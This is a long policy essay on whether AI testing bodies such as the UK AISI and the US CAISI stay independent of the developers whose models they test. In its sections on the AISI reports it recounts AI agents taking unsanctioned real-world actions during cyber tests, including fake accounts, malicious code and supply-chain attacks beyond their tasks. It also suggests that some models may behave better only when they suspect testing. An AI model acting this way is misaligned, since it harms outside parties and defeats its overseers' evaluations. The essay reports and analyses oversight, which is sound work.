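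The figures do not show how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere. The nine runs were not independent failures, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. AISI staff had also misconfigured some tasks, so the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed within the rules. But it misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI could not tell when the agent realised it was dealing with the real world and when it thought the situation was fictional.

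AISI named both models, counted their actions separately and published within a week of discovering the incident. It also admitted that it had failed to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable, and that nobody had monitored the runs closely enough as they happened. It said it would arrange a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

This openness is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because AISI could hardly have kept the incident secret. The agents had acted in public, and AISI had to warn GitHub, which hosted the software project, and other people affected. It also had its own mistakes to explain. A deferential tester might have published something similar, though it would have been tempted to write about "a frontier model" and leave out the count for each developer.

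Anthropic responded calmly, saying it looked forward to "partnering with the UK AISI to learn more about this incident", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October it published its own study of the model's behaviour, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside a separate report by AISI. It accepted AISI's count of nine runs out of 43.

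Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Anthropic's training may have improved, or the newer models may have been more aware of being tested, which would make their good behaviour much less reassuring. A body that had become merely Anthropic's partner would have had good reason to settle that disagreement in private.

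### GPT-6 Astra

AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra are better evidence, because hardly anyone outside AISI and OpenAI needed to know about them. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, an article in The Next Web, covers the results AISI published on 28 September 2026. AISI had tested a pre-release version, again with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its assigned task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

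This time the whole exercise was simulated, so the model could not harm outsiders. But the simulation also makes the result harder to interpret, because a model might behave differently if it suspected that the targets were not real. AISI had also turned off filters that the public version of Astra has. The percentages therefore describe the model's tendencies under test conditions, not how often customers would see such an attack.

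AISI published a figure for Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, that was more than four times as high as the older model's. A tester anxious to please OpenAI could have left out that comparison and reported only that Astra was highly capable. But AISI published the figure three and a half weeks after OpenAI had begun releasing the model, so early customers did not have the information when they decided whether to use it.

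The timing was awkward for AISI too. Four days earlier, Politico had reported the White House's request to withhold new models from Britain. The British government was in the middle of several weeks of talks to keep early access, and a nervous official could easily have postponed the report until they ended. The talks also weaken the argument that AISI spoke freely because it had little left to lose.

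A calculation with invented probabilities shows how much these two reports should change an outsider's mind. Suppose the outsider at first thinks AISI is equally likely to be independent or deferential. An independent body would have had a 95% chance of publishing the August report, and a deferential one an 80% chance, because the incident was bound to come out. For the Astra results, the chances might be 70% for an independent body and 20% for a deferential one. The Astra results alone would then raise the probability that AISI is independent from 50% to about 78%, and the two reports together would raise it to about 81%. If the dispute with Washington had left AISI so little to lose that even a deferential body would have had a 40% chance of publishing the Astra results, the combined figure would fall to about 68%.

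### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November, AISI's two directors sent Burnham a four-page letter about the risks of rapid progress in AI. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) told him that AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control them, though they said they were "highly uncertain". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

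This is blunt advice about the products of every company AISI depends on. But the passages that Burnham and reporters quoted criticise the industry as a whole. They do not name a developer or discuss the terms of access or the models AISI was refused. Fear of losing access should affect a general warning much less, because no single company has a particular reason to retaliate.

Some developers were giving similar warnings. On the day Burnham told MPs about the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. AISI did not need much courage to give ministers a warning that Amodei might have given them too.

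The letter became public because Burnham asked AISI to publish it, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. He wanted international agreement on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and the letter supported his case. If it had undermined his plans, he might not have asked, and outsiders would have known nothing about AISI's advice. Outsiders may likewise know nothing about frank private warnings concerning particular developers.

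Burnham's office also described access in voluntary terms. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. This offer came nearly three months after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, and companies could still decline it.

### Telling deference from secrecy

AISI's harsh reports show that it can sometimes publish bad news about the companies it relies on, but not how often it decides against publishing. If AISI had found 10 serious failures in 2026 and published two, its public record would look the same as if it had found two and published both.

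A tester may withhold a finding for reasons other than deference to the developer, and different reasons should show up differently in what it does publish.

| Reason for silence | What the tester would leave out | When readers should learn more |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Details that would help someone repeat an attack | After the developer has repaired the flaw |
| Trade secrets | How the model or its safeguards work | The general result can appear at once |
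| Scientific doubt | A result the testers have not been able to repeat | When further tests confirm it |
| Deference | The developer's name, the seriousness of the flaw or how poor the access was | When a newer model has made the finding harmless, or never |

By this standard, AISI had a good security reason to leave the details of the attacks out of its August report. Security is a much weaker reason for its use of colour names for models in May 2024. DSIT's omission of company names from its summary of the Trends Report is harder to judge, because the report was meant to describe the whole field, but it looks more like a courtesy to developers than a precaution against criminals.

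A better test would compare AISI's reports on two kinds of model from the same company. OpenAI and Google have both released open-weight models, which AISI can examine without permission, and more advanced models, which it can examine early only by invitation. If AISI described similar flaws more gently in the more advanced models, politics and nationality could not explain the difference. Open-weight models are usually less capable, so researchers would have to compare flaws of similar seriousness rather than whole reports.

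The most convincing comparison would need an auditor who is allowed to read AISI's unpublished work. The auditor could take every evaluation that AISI completed over two years, remove the developers' names, and have independent experts score how serious each finding was and how dangerous it would be to publish. If, among findings that were equally serious and equally safe to publish, AISI was slower to publish those about companies whose next models it was about to request, fear of losing access would be the most likely cause. The auditor could also compare the reports with the plans that AISI's staff write before a test, to see whether embarrassing measurements were left out.

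Even this would miss tests that staff never proposed because they expected a developer to object. It would also cover fairly few models, so only a large difference would be convincing. But it would be far more informative than counting public reports.

MPs could press for an audit like this, but they have had trouble getting even a meeting with AISI. Byrne (2026), the chair of the Business and Trade Committee, complained to de Zoete in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* on 7 September 2026 that AISI had taken almost two months to respond properly to a request, and had then proposed a date during the party conference season, when the committee's members would be away. AISI was dealing with the aftermath of the July incident at the time, and a slow reply to MPs is not evidence of deference to developers, but it does suggest that Parliament would have to insist on an audit.

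## What developers gain from government testing

AISI's reports on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra embarrassed Anthropic and OpenAI, yet both companies kept working with it. One obvious reason is that they get free help with security, which also benefits the public. Another is that working with AISI can legitimize them, by giving them credibility or relief from other rules.

A developer should want a thorough tester if its goal is a safer product. But a developer that mainly wants credibility or legal relief only needs a tester with official status, and may prefer one that works quickly.

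### What a system card can imply

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes the model's abilities, its risks and the tests it went through. Transformer noticed that recent OpenAI and Anthropic cards include flaws that AISI found. This counts in the companies' favour, because a company that wanted only an endorsement would probably have left the flaws out.

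Still, a list of flaws can make a developer look good if it has fixed them, because the list suggests that the government tested thoroughly and the developer responded. To judge the test, a customer would also need to know how many days AISI had, which version of the model it tested and whether it attacked the safeguards again after the fixes. A card could describe every flaw truthfully but omit these details, and give the impression that AISI had certified the model as safe, which AISI's tests cannot do.

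The testers are not well placed to correct such an impression. AISI left the companies to write the main public account of the 2025 safeguard work, and its results on GPT-6 Astra came out only after the launch. As long as CAISI stays silent, a developer that mentions a CAISI test has little reason to fear that CAISI will publicly contradict it.

OpenAI has also used its agreement with CAISI as a credential. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, Lehane (2025) wrote that OpenAI was among the first companies of its kind to work with the federal government on testing. He cited no test results, and his main purpose was to ask for something in return.

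### Access in exchange for relief

OpenAI had first suggested an exchange five months earlier, when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. In the company's submission of 13 March 2025, Lehane (2025) proposed that the government receive information and access "in exchange for providing the private sector relief" from state laws. He counted 781 AI bills state legislators had introduced that year.

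Under this plan, the Commerce Department would give companies a single "front door" to the federal government, perhaps by "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute. Participation would be "purely voluntary and optional." Companies that took part would get "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations" on the security of the most advanced models. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, though according to a footnote, only Congress could preempt state law. The government would also protect the information companies shared and create "glide paths" to help them win public contracts.

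Lehane made the same case in an interview reported by Insurance Journal (2025), suggesting that the institute could be the main point of contact between the government and companies. Three months after the submission, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute and gave it a mission that closely matched parts of the proposal.

| What OpenAI proposed in March 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
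| A single "front door" to the federal government | Lutnick made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in June 2025 |
| Tests of foreign models for back doors and malign influence | Lutnick told CAISI to look for hidden behaviour and foreign influence in rivals' models |
| Coordinated technical standards for national security risks | Lutnick told CAISI to help industry develop voluntary standards |
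| Preemption of state rules for companies that take part | Congress had not passed it by early December 2026 |

This is the strongest evidence of capture in CAISI's record, because a leading developer asked in writing for much of what the government then did. Carpenter and Moss's test requires showing that the request helped cause the change, which is harder. The White House received more than 8,700 submissions, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*, and officials who already disliked regulation and worried about China could have written Lutnick's list without OpenAI's help. Records of meetings between the company and the Commerce Department that spring might settle the question, but none are public.

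In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI applied the idea to a single state, California. The state was considering a law on the most advanced models, and Lehane asked it to treat developers as compliant if they "sign onto a parallel regulatory framework", such as the European Union's code of practice for AI, or "enter into a safety-oriented agreement with a relevant US federal government agency". In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) named CAISI as an example of such an agency.

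Under that wording, a developer would have satisfied California's law by signing an agreement with CAISI, before CAISI had tested anything. The letter included no minimum standard for the agreement, no requirement that a model do well in the tests, and no explanation of what would happen if the developer later withheld a model. CAISI's tests also concern national security, so passing one would reveal little about whether a developer had published its safety plans and reported serious incidents, as California wanted.

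Lehane reasonably argued for federal testing because some tests need secret information and security expertise that "a state simply cannot" provide. California could hardly check by itself whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon. That is a reason for California to leave those tests to CAISI, but the state can still require companies to publish their safety plans.

Newsom signed the law, SB 53, seven weeks after the letter (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). OpenAI did not get the general exemption it had asked for.

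Protection from lawsuits could be worth as much to developers as relief from state rules. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action because its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Anthropic warns investors in the prospectus for its share sale of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company in court might cite government tests as evidence that it took reasonable care, even if the tests did not cover the behaviour that caused the harm.

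### The draft Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The draft would have both given CAISI a larger role, by writing it into law with $100 million a year, and stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

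*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) would not have let states "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States would have kept laws that apply to everyone, such as consumer protection laws, and laws about what happens once a model is in use. People could still have sued under the common law.

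The draft would also have required the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors, with fines of up to $1 million a day. These rules came largely from SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) predicted that preemption would affect those three laws most, so developers would mostly have exchanged three sets of duties for one national set.

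But some duties would have disappeared. *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act* (2026), a guide to the draft from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, lists two other California laws that the draft would have overridden, one only in part. The first requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, while the draft would have exempted smaller developers from its own transparency reports. The second requires large AI companies to watermark the images, audio and video their systems produce, while the draft offered only voluntary standards for watermarking.

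OpenAI proposed relief for companies that took part in federal testing, while the draft gave it to every developer, including any that refused to let CAISI test a model. Strictly speaking, the draft's relief would not have been legitimation, because it did not depend on a developer having been tested.

CAISI could still have helped make the relief acceptable. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A sponsor who wanted to try again needed a better answer for who would protect the public while the states could not, and a larger CAISI was part of that answer. CAISI's reputation would then have helped justify limits on state law, even if its scientists had no opinion on them.

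The draft also contained a clause that could have limited what CAISI disclosed about its tests. Information that a developer gave CAISI could not be made public without the developer's consent, and no federal or state government could use it to regulate the activity it concerned. This would have protected trade secrets and encouraged engineers to be candid. But the clause does not make clear whether such information includes the results of CAISI's tests on a model the developer supplied. If so, the developer could have vetoed their publication.

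Critics focused on preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, who said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". By July, Transformer was reporting that the preemption clause had "all but killed" the draft's chances in that Congress.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), it would stop states from adding duties in only three areas: openness about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. It would give the main powers to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, and the summary does not mention CAISI. The new bill therefore kept limits on state law without the larger CAISI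 that the first draft had paired with them.

The bill moved further from what developers wanted after Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 22 November, Obernolte was still saying that Congress could pass a bill before the end of the year (Townhall, *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI*, 2026).

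The federal government has also helped developers against state laws whether or not they agreed to testing. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the administration's attempts to override state laws is a statute. But these attempts reduce what CAISI can offer, because a developer has less reason to trade access for relief it expects to get anyway.

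### Investment, public contracts and an accord

In Britain, the same agreements cover testing and business. In 2025, the government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. Each covered research on AI security along with investment in Britain or the use of the company's technology in public services. The Anthropic memorandum, which came out on the day AISI took its present name, covered the possible use of Claude models in government services. OpenAI's covered investment in data centres and sharing technical information with AISI.

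Agreements to work with the government on schools or data centres give developers more than a safety test could. They make a company look like a national partner, and customers may not separate that from AISI's work. The agreements also give ministers a reason to worry about AISI's reports. If a minister were about to announce a new OpenAI data centre in the same week that AISI wanted to publish an embarrassing finding about OpenAI's latest model, an official might suggest delaying the finding even if nobody at OpenAI had complained.

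There is no public evidence that this has happened. AISI named Anthropic's model in its August 2026 report on unsanctioned actions, 18 months after the company signed its memorandum. Some combination of these roles is also hard to avoid, because a government will want to use the technology it tests, and officials who buy AI systems have good reason to want AISI's advice. It would be safer if one minister were responsible for the investment and another for AISI's decisions to publish.

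The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 offered developers credibility without any government test. Duball, who calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it after meeting Trump. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and enough authority for the staff who oversee them. They also promised outside assessments and a board committee to review reports on the controls.

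The administration announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He continued to oppose federal legislation, and Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the accord was only "a start". It may lead to useful audits, but the companies got to stand beside the president and promise safety before any auditor had reported.

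The list of signatories shows that public credibility is only loosely connected to government testing. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, although neither has an announced agreement with CAISI. Microsoft has such an agreement but did not sign.

Large developers also gained early knowledge of the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those at a White House meeting on 4 August about the framework for voluntary tests. The government kept the framework private, which annoyed smaller AI companies. A start-up cannot easily show customers that it meets the government's standards if only its larger competitors have seen them.

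### When developers choose the tester

The accord, like the private evaluations that Amodei and Altman have promoted, relies on outside assessors. With more testers, fewer flaws should go unnoticed. Developers may also use several testers with different skills for the same model. But if developers can choose among testers, each tester has less power to insist on good access.

Suppose that announcing a government test is worth 10 units to a developer. The government tester asks for 20 days of testing, a version of the model without safeguards, and the right to publish its findings, which together reduce the developer's benefit by 7 units. If no other tester is available, the developer accepts and gains 3 units.

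Now suppose a private firm offers a test that is worth 8 to the developer and imposes a burden of only 2, because the firm asks for five days and lets the developer approve the report. The developer gains 6 from the private test, so it turns the government down. To compete, the government tester would have to reduce the burden of its own terms to 4 or less. It might give up the right to publish, even if neither side threatened the other.

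The government tester can win the developer back by offering something the private firm cannot, such as secret knowledge of foreign hackers' methods. If that raised the value of its test from 10 to 14, the developer would gain 7 on the original terms and choose the government again. This fits the record of AISI and CAISI, which have had their deepest access for work on hacking and dangerous biology. They will probably find it harder to get good terms on subjects where a private firm seems just as expert, such as whether a company follows its own safety plan.

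Developers can also choose among governments. In 2024, Meta prioritized its relationship with the American institute over the one with AISI. The White House framework now gives American developers another official test to cite, run partly by security agencies that publish little.

Obernolte and Trahan's bills both try to make private testing more demanding. Large developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor with a government licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, this auditor could see a developer's unredacted records at any time, far better access than AISI or CAISI is known to have. The auditor would also have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model.

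A developer could not avoid such an audit, but it could choose the auditor. The licence would rule out the worst firms, but a licensed firm might still win customers by being quick and lenient. The sponsors evidently saw this danger, because under the FRONTIER Act Congress's audit office would report every year on the auditors' independence from the AI industry. The earlier draft had protected auditors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had checked. Such protection might persuade more firms to take on the work, but it would remove one of the main reasons to do it carefully.

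A law requiring developers to hire an evaluator might weaken the government testers. In the invented example, it would not improve the government's terms, because a private test would satisfy the law. Congress could avoid this by requiring both a private audit of how the company is run and a separate government test of what its model can do.

### Why developers want a stronger CAISI

OpenAI has asked for a stronger government tester, and defenders of the developers can point out that a company seeking automatic approval would not do that. A better-funded CAISI would find more flaws in OpenAI's models, including some that would be expensive to fix.

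Whether OpenAI would benefit from a stronger CAISI depends on how CAISI is strengthened. More money and better staff would make it more useful to the company. If CAISI led other agencies, OpenAI would not have to deal with several of them. Authority to demand a model, or to publish without the developer's agreement, would give CAISI power over OpenAI. In its 2025 submission, OpenAI asked for a coordinated federal effort with testing facilities and access to classified information about threats, but insisted that participation be voluntary.

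Self-interest explains that combination well, because the company would get expert help and one set of rules and could still refuse a test. The savings for the industry could be large, though estimates are unreliable. The trade group CCIA has claimed that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue from faster use of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

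Some of OpenAI's requests do not fit a purely selfish motive. It wanted California to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies could better afford, although a company trying to burden its rivals would have wanted the opposite. Alex Goryachev (2026) reports on his website that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by adding monitoring of models during training and tougher cybersecurity rules. If he is right, the company asked for heavier state duties a year after trying to have a CAISI agreement count as compliance. It did so weeks after the Hugging Face incident, so it may have been trying to repair its reputation, or it may have learned from what happened, or both.

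OpenAI's people probably believe that expert federal testing is good for the public, but they have also tried to use it to get relief that the tests would not justify. Trahan's latest outline would create federal audits and safety duties but leave stronger state laws in place. Developers that mainly want relief from the states would have little reason to support it, so supporting it would be a way for developers to show that better oversight matters more to them. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the earlier version, which offered the industry more.

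## Whether movement of staff weakens scrutiny

AISI and CAISI need staff who understand the most advanced models, and most people with that knowledge have worked for a developer or could easily get a job with one. Movement between the two, known as the revolving door, could make a testing body lenient even if it has good access and is free to publish. It could also be the only way to get good enough testers.

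### What a future employer is paying for

Economists have made opposite predictions about officials who hope for a job in industry. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) calls them the rent-seeking and human capital hypotheses. Under the rent-seeking hypothesis, companies hire former officials for their contacts and influence, so officials go easy on companies they might want to join. Under the human capital hypothesis, companies hire them for their skill, so officials enforce the rules more strictly to learn the subject and show their ability. In a 1995 model by Yeon-Koo Che, the outcome depends on whether an employer is paying for contacts and influence or for skill.

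Both could happen inside AISI. A researcher who finds a way round every safeguard on OpenAI's newest model gives OpenAI's security team a strong reason to hire her. An official who arranges access and discusses the wording of reports is useful to a developer partly because he gets on well with people on both sides, and a harsh report could damage those relationships. If the hope of a job with a developer makes anyone at AISI lenient, it is more likely to be managers than the people who attack the models.

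People who arrive from industry bring knowledge that a career civil servant would need years to acquire, but they may still feel loyal to old colleagues or own shares in their former employer. Officials who leave pose another risk. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* mentions the worry that former regulators use inside knowledge to benefit a new employer. A former AISI tester might know the weak points in a competitor's safeguards, or the questions in AISI's unpublished tests, which would help a developer train a model to do well on them.

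### Patent examiners, SEC lawyers and credit analysts

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, provide strong evidence that patent examiners are lenient toward firms that later hire them. They linked more than a million American patent applications, from late 2001 to 2015, to the examiners who decided them and the law firms that filed them. Examiners who later left to work for one of these firms had approved its applications at a rate 12.6% to 17.6% higher (about 8.5 to 12 percentage points) than those of other firms. The patent office assigns applications within each technical field more or less at random, so examiners could not simply have picked easy cases from a firm they liked.

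Their model shows why such a result is hard to interpret. The protection y that an examiner gives a firm is

y = θx + η + ε,

where x is how much the examiner wants to work there, and η and ε together are what the examiner honestly thinks the firm deserves. Capture means that θ is above zero. The trouble is that η may rise and fall with x. An examiner who admires a firm's work may approve more of its applications and also want to join it, without doing it any favours. An AISI researcher who thinks Anthropic is unusually careful might likewise write kindly about its models and later take a job there.

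Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked for leniency that admiration for one firm would not explain. Examiners were also generous to other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, which they might well have applied to for jobs. With the strictest controls, this effect was 5 percentage points, more than half the effect for the employer itself. Examiners favoured firms near their old universities as well, and the favouritism shrank in years when firms were hiring few examiners. The patents examiners granted to their future employers later received 21% to 27% fewer citations, which suggests the inventions were weaker.

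The data cannot show whether examiners struck secret bargains with firms or had a social habit of being nice to firms that might hire them. They also cannot show whether the hope of a better job made examiners work harder overall. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against concluding from their results alone that governments should restrict where officials work next.

A study by deHaan and colleagues found evidence against the idea that staff movement weakens scrutiny. They followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, through 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

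SEC lawyers who later left for private firms were on average no softer than their colleagues, and they won more in cases with damages. The toughest were those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. When the later employer was at the 75th percentile for this kind of work rather than the median, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive were 7.4% more likely. On some measures, however, lawyers who joined these firms had been weaker enforcers if they worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff, both situations in which contacts should be most useful.

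The study examines cases only after the SEC has filed charges, which is its largest gap. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer might have dropped the case earlier, and the SEC does not release data on people it investigated but did not charge. In the New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said the group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before litigation. The study also leaves out the SEC's leaders and the people who write its rules. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on the SEC's departing enforcement staff inconclusive.

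In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared the ratings of credit analysts, who judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, with those of other agencies. They found that analysts who went to work for a company they had rated inflated its ratings before the move, but not the ratings of other companies, and that the inflated ratings became less informative about credit quality. The effect was modest, about 10% of a standard deviation according to Tabakovic and Wollmann. The comparison is valid only if the two sets of ratings would otherwise have moved together, and the analysts worked for private agencies, so the result may not carry over to civil servants.

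Elisabeth Kempf's research on analysts who rated complex securities helps reconcile these findings. Analysts who later joined investment banks were more accurate than their colleagues, except on securities that their future employers had underwritten. She estimates in *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) that a one standard deviation rise in an analyst's chance of a job at an underwriting bank improved accuracy by 38% to 44%. Career ambition can therefore make someone better at the job in general but more lenient toward a future employer.

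The patent and credit studies looked for that kind of favouritism by checking how officials or analysts treated the firms that later hired them. The SEC study mainly compared lawyers with one another, so it could more easily miss such favouritism. The employers' interests also differed. A law firm that defends clients against the SEC loses little when an SEC lawyer wins a big case against someone else's client, and may decide that she would be worth hiring. A patent firm benefits directly when an examiner approves its application. Court cases are also fairly visible, whereas supervisors at the patent office usually approved junior examiners' decisions without much checking.

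Like the companies in the credit study, an AI developer might hire the people who assess its products. But it can also benefit from a tester's harshest finding by fixing the flaw. The patent and credit results are therefore probably the better guide to how testers will judge wording or acceptable risk, while the SEC result is probably the better guide to how hard they will look for flaws.

There are also very few employers. If testers were lenient towards every company that might hire them, as the patent examiners were, AISI would be lenient towards nearly all the developers that give it unreleased models, so comparing its reports on OpenAI with its reports on Anthropic would not reveal the leniency.

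### Cultural capture

Officials may also come to share an industry's outlook even if they want nothing from it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) cites research suggesting that SEC division heads who pass through the revolving door may expose the agency to cultural biases. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, explains how this could happen. He describes cultural capture as influence through "shared but not explicitly stated understandings about the world" and identifies three ways it reaches officials.

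Movement of staff may weaken scrutiny by giving regulators and industry a shared identity. People trust those they see as members of their own group, even when the group is arbitrary. In one experiment, trainee officers in the Swiss military trusted members of their own platoon more than other trainees, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. Kwak thinks the revolving door creates this kind of trust in financial regulation, because the regulators and the bankers' representatives are often the same people at different points in their careers. In 2010, officials from a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution. An executive from another office introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the institution's bank regulator.

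Officials also defer to people with higher status, even on matters where that status is irrelevant. In another experiment, researchers labelled some players "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz scores, and those players then received more money in a bargaining game. Officials are also more open to people they know socially and will meet again.

Personal ties and differences in status could sway AI testers. An AISI researcher may have studied with the Anthropic engineer she meets every week, and he probably earns several times as much as she does and works with models that nobody outside the company has seen. When he says a weakness does not matter in practice, she may believe him more readily than she would believe a campaigner who says it does.

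But shared identity need not favour developers. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with staff at the Environmental Protection Agency, who often take the job because they want to protect the environment. Many AISI researchers joined because they worry about dangerous AI, and some people leave developers for the same reason. Their outlook may affect which risks AISI studies more than how harshly it judges developers. Researchers who have spent years on catastrophic risks may give little thought to consumer fraud, and many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic would share their priorities.

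Cultural capture is also very hard to prove. Kwak concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) that regulatory decisions always have several possible causes and that data on officials' social lives are scarce. Cultural capture does not necessarily meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, since officials can absorb an industry's views without the industry having set out to influence them.

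### Inspectors and oil companies

The Minerals Management Service, which inspected offshore oil and gas platforms for the US Interior Department, had both problems. In May 2010, a month after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, the department's acting inspector general, Mary Kendall, released a report on the service's office in Lake Charles, Louisiana. The investigation had begun before the explosion and was not about that rig. Investigators found that staff had accepted hunting and fishing trips, meals and sports tickets from companies they oversaw.

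In the summer of 2008, one inspector carried out four inspections of platforms run by the Island Operating Company while he was negotiating for a job there, which he later took. He reported no violations. That does not prove that he ignored any, but nobody could rely on his reports as evidence that there were none.

Kendall worried most about how easily inspectors moved between industry and government. The office's manager told investigators that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and that they had grown up in the same towns as the companies' employees and hunted and fished with them. Kwak's three kinds of influence were all present before anyone offered a gift or a job. Kendall also found that gifts became less common after the service dismissed a regional supervisor in 2007 for taking them, so enforcing the rules seems to have made some difference.

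AISI's procedures give a single employee less discretion than the Lake Charles inspector had. Research directors and outside advisers review its evaluation plans, and colleagues can repeat an automated test. Those checks do not cover a private phone call about how many days of access a developer will give, or a manager's decision to leave a paragraph out of a summary. There is no public evidence of comparable gifts or job negotiations at AISI or CAISI.

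### Moves into and out of the testing bodies

Several of the best-known people at the two bodies have worked for developers.

| Person | Role in government | Connection with a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety at the American institute from April 2024 | Had led research at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended; had been a trustee of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board |
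| Geoffrey Irving | AISI's research director, later its chief scientist | Had led a safety research team at Google DeepMind; earlier worked at OpenAI |
| Jade Leung | AISI's chief technology officer | Had led work on AI governance at OpenAI |
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the American institute, from February 2024 to February 2025 | Joined Anthropic later in 2025 |
| Collin Burns | Briefly CAISI's director in April 2026 | Had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic |

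Outside reviewers have these connections too. METR, which AISI said it would ask to review its July 2026 incident, began as part of the research centre that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Such connections exist partly because the field is so small that hardly anyone could review a test of an advanced AI agent without knowing some of the people who built the agent or ran the test.

A career move is not evidence of bias. Christiano, Irving and Leung brought knowledge of how developers train and test models, which AISI and CAISI needed to ask useful questions. The little data on officials hired from industry is reassuring. deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who had come from private firms had case results that did not differ systematically from those of other lawyers, though this finding rests on a smaller sample of only 195 lawyer-case pairings.

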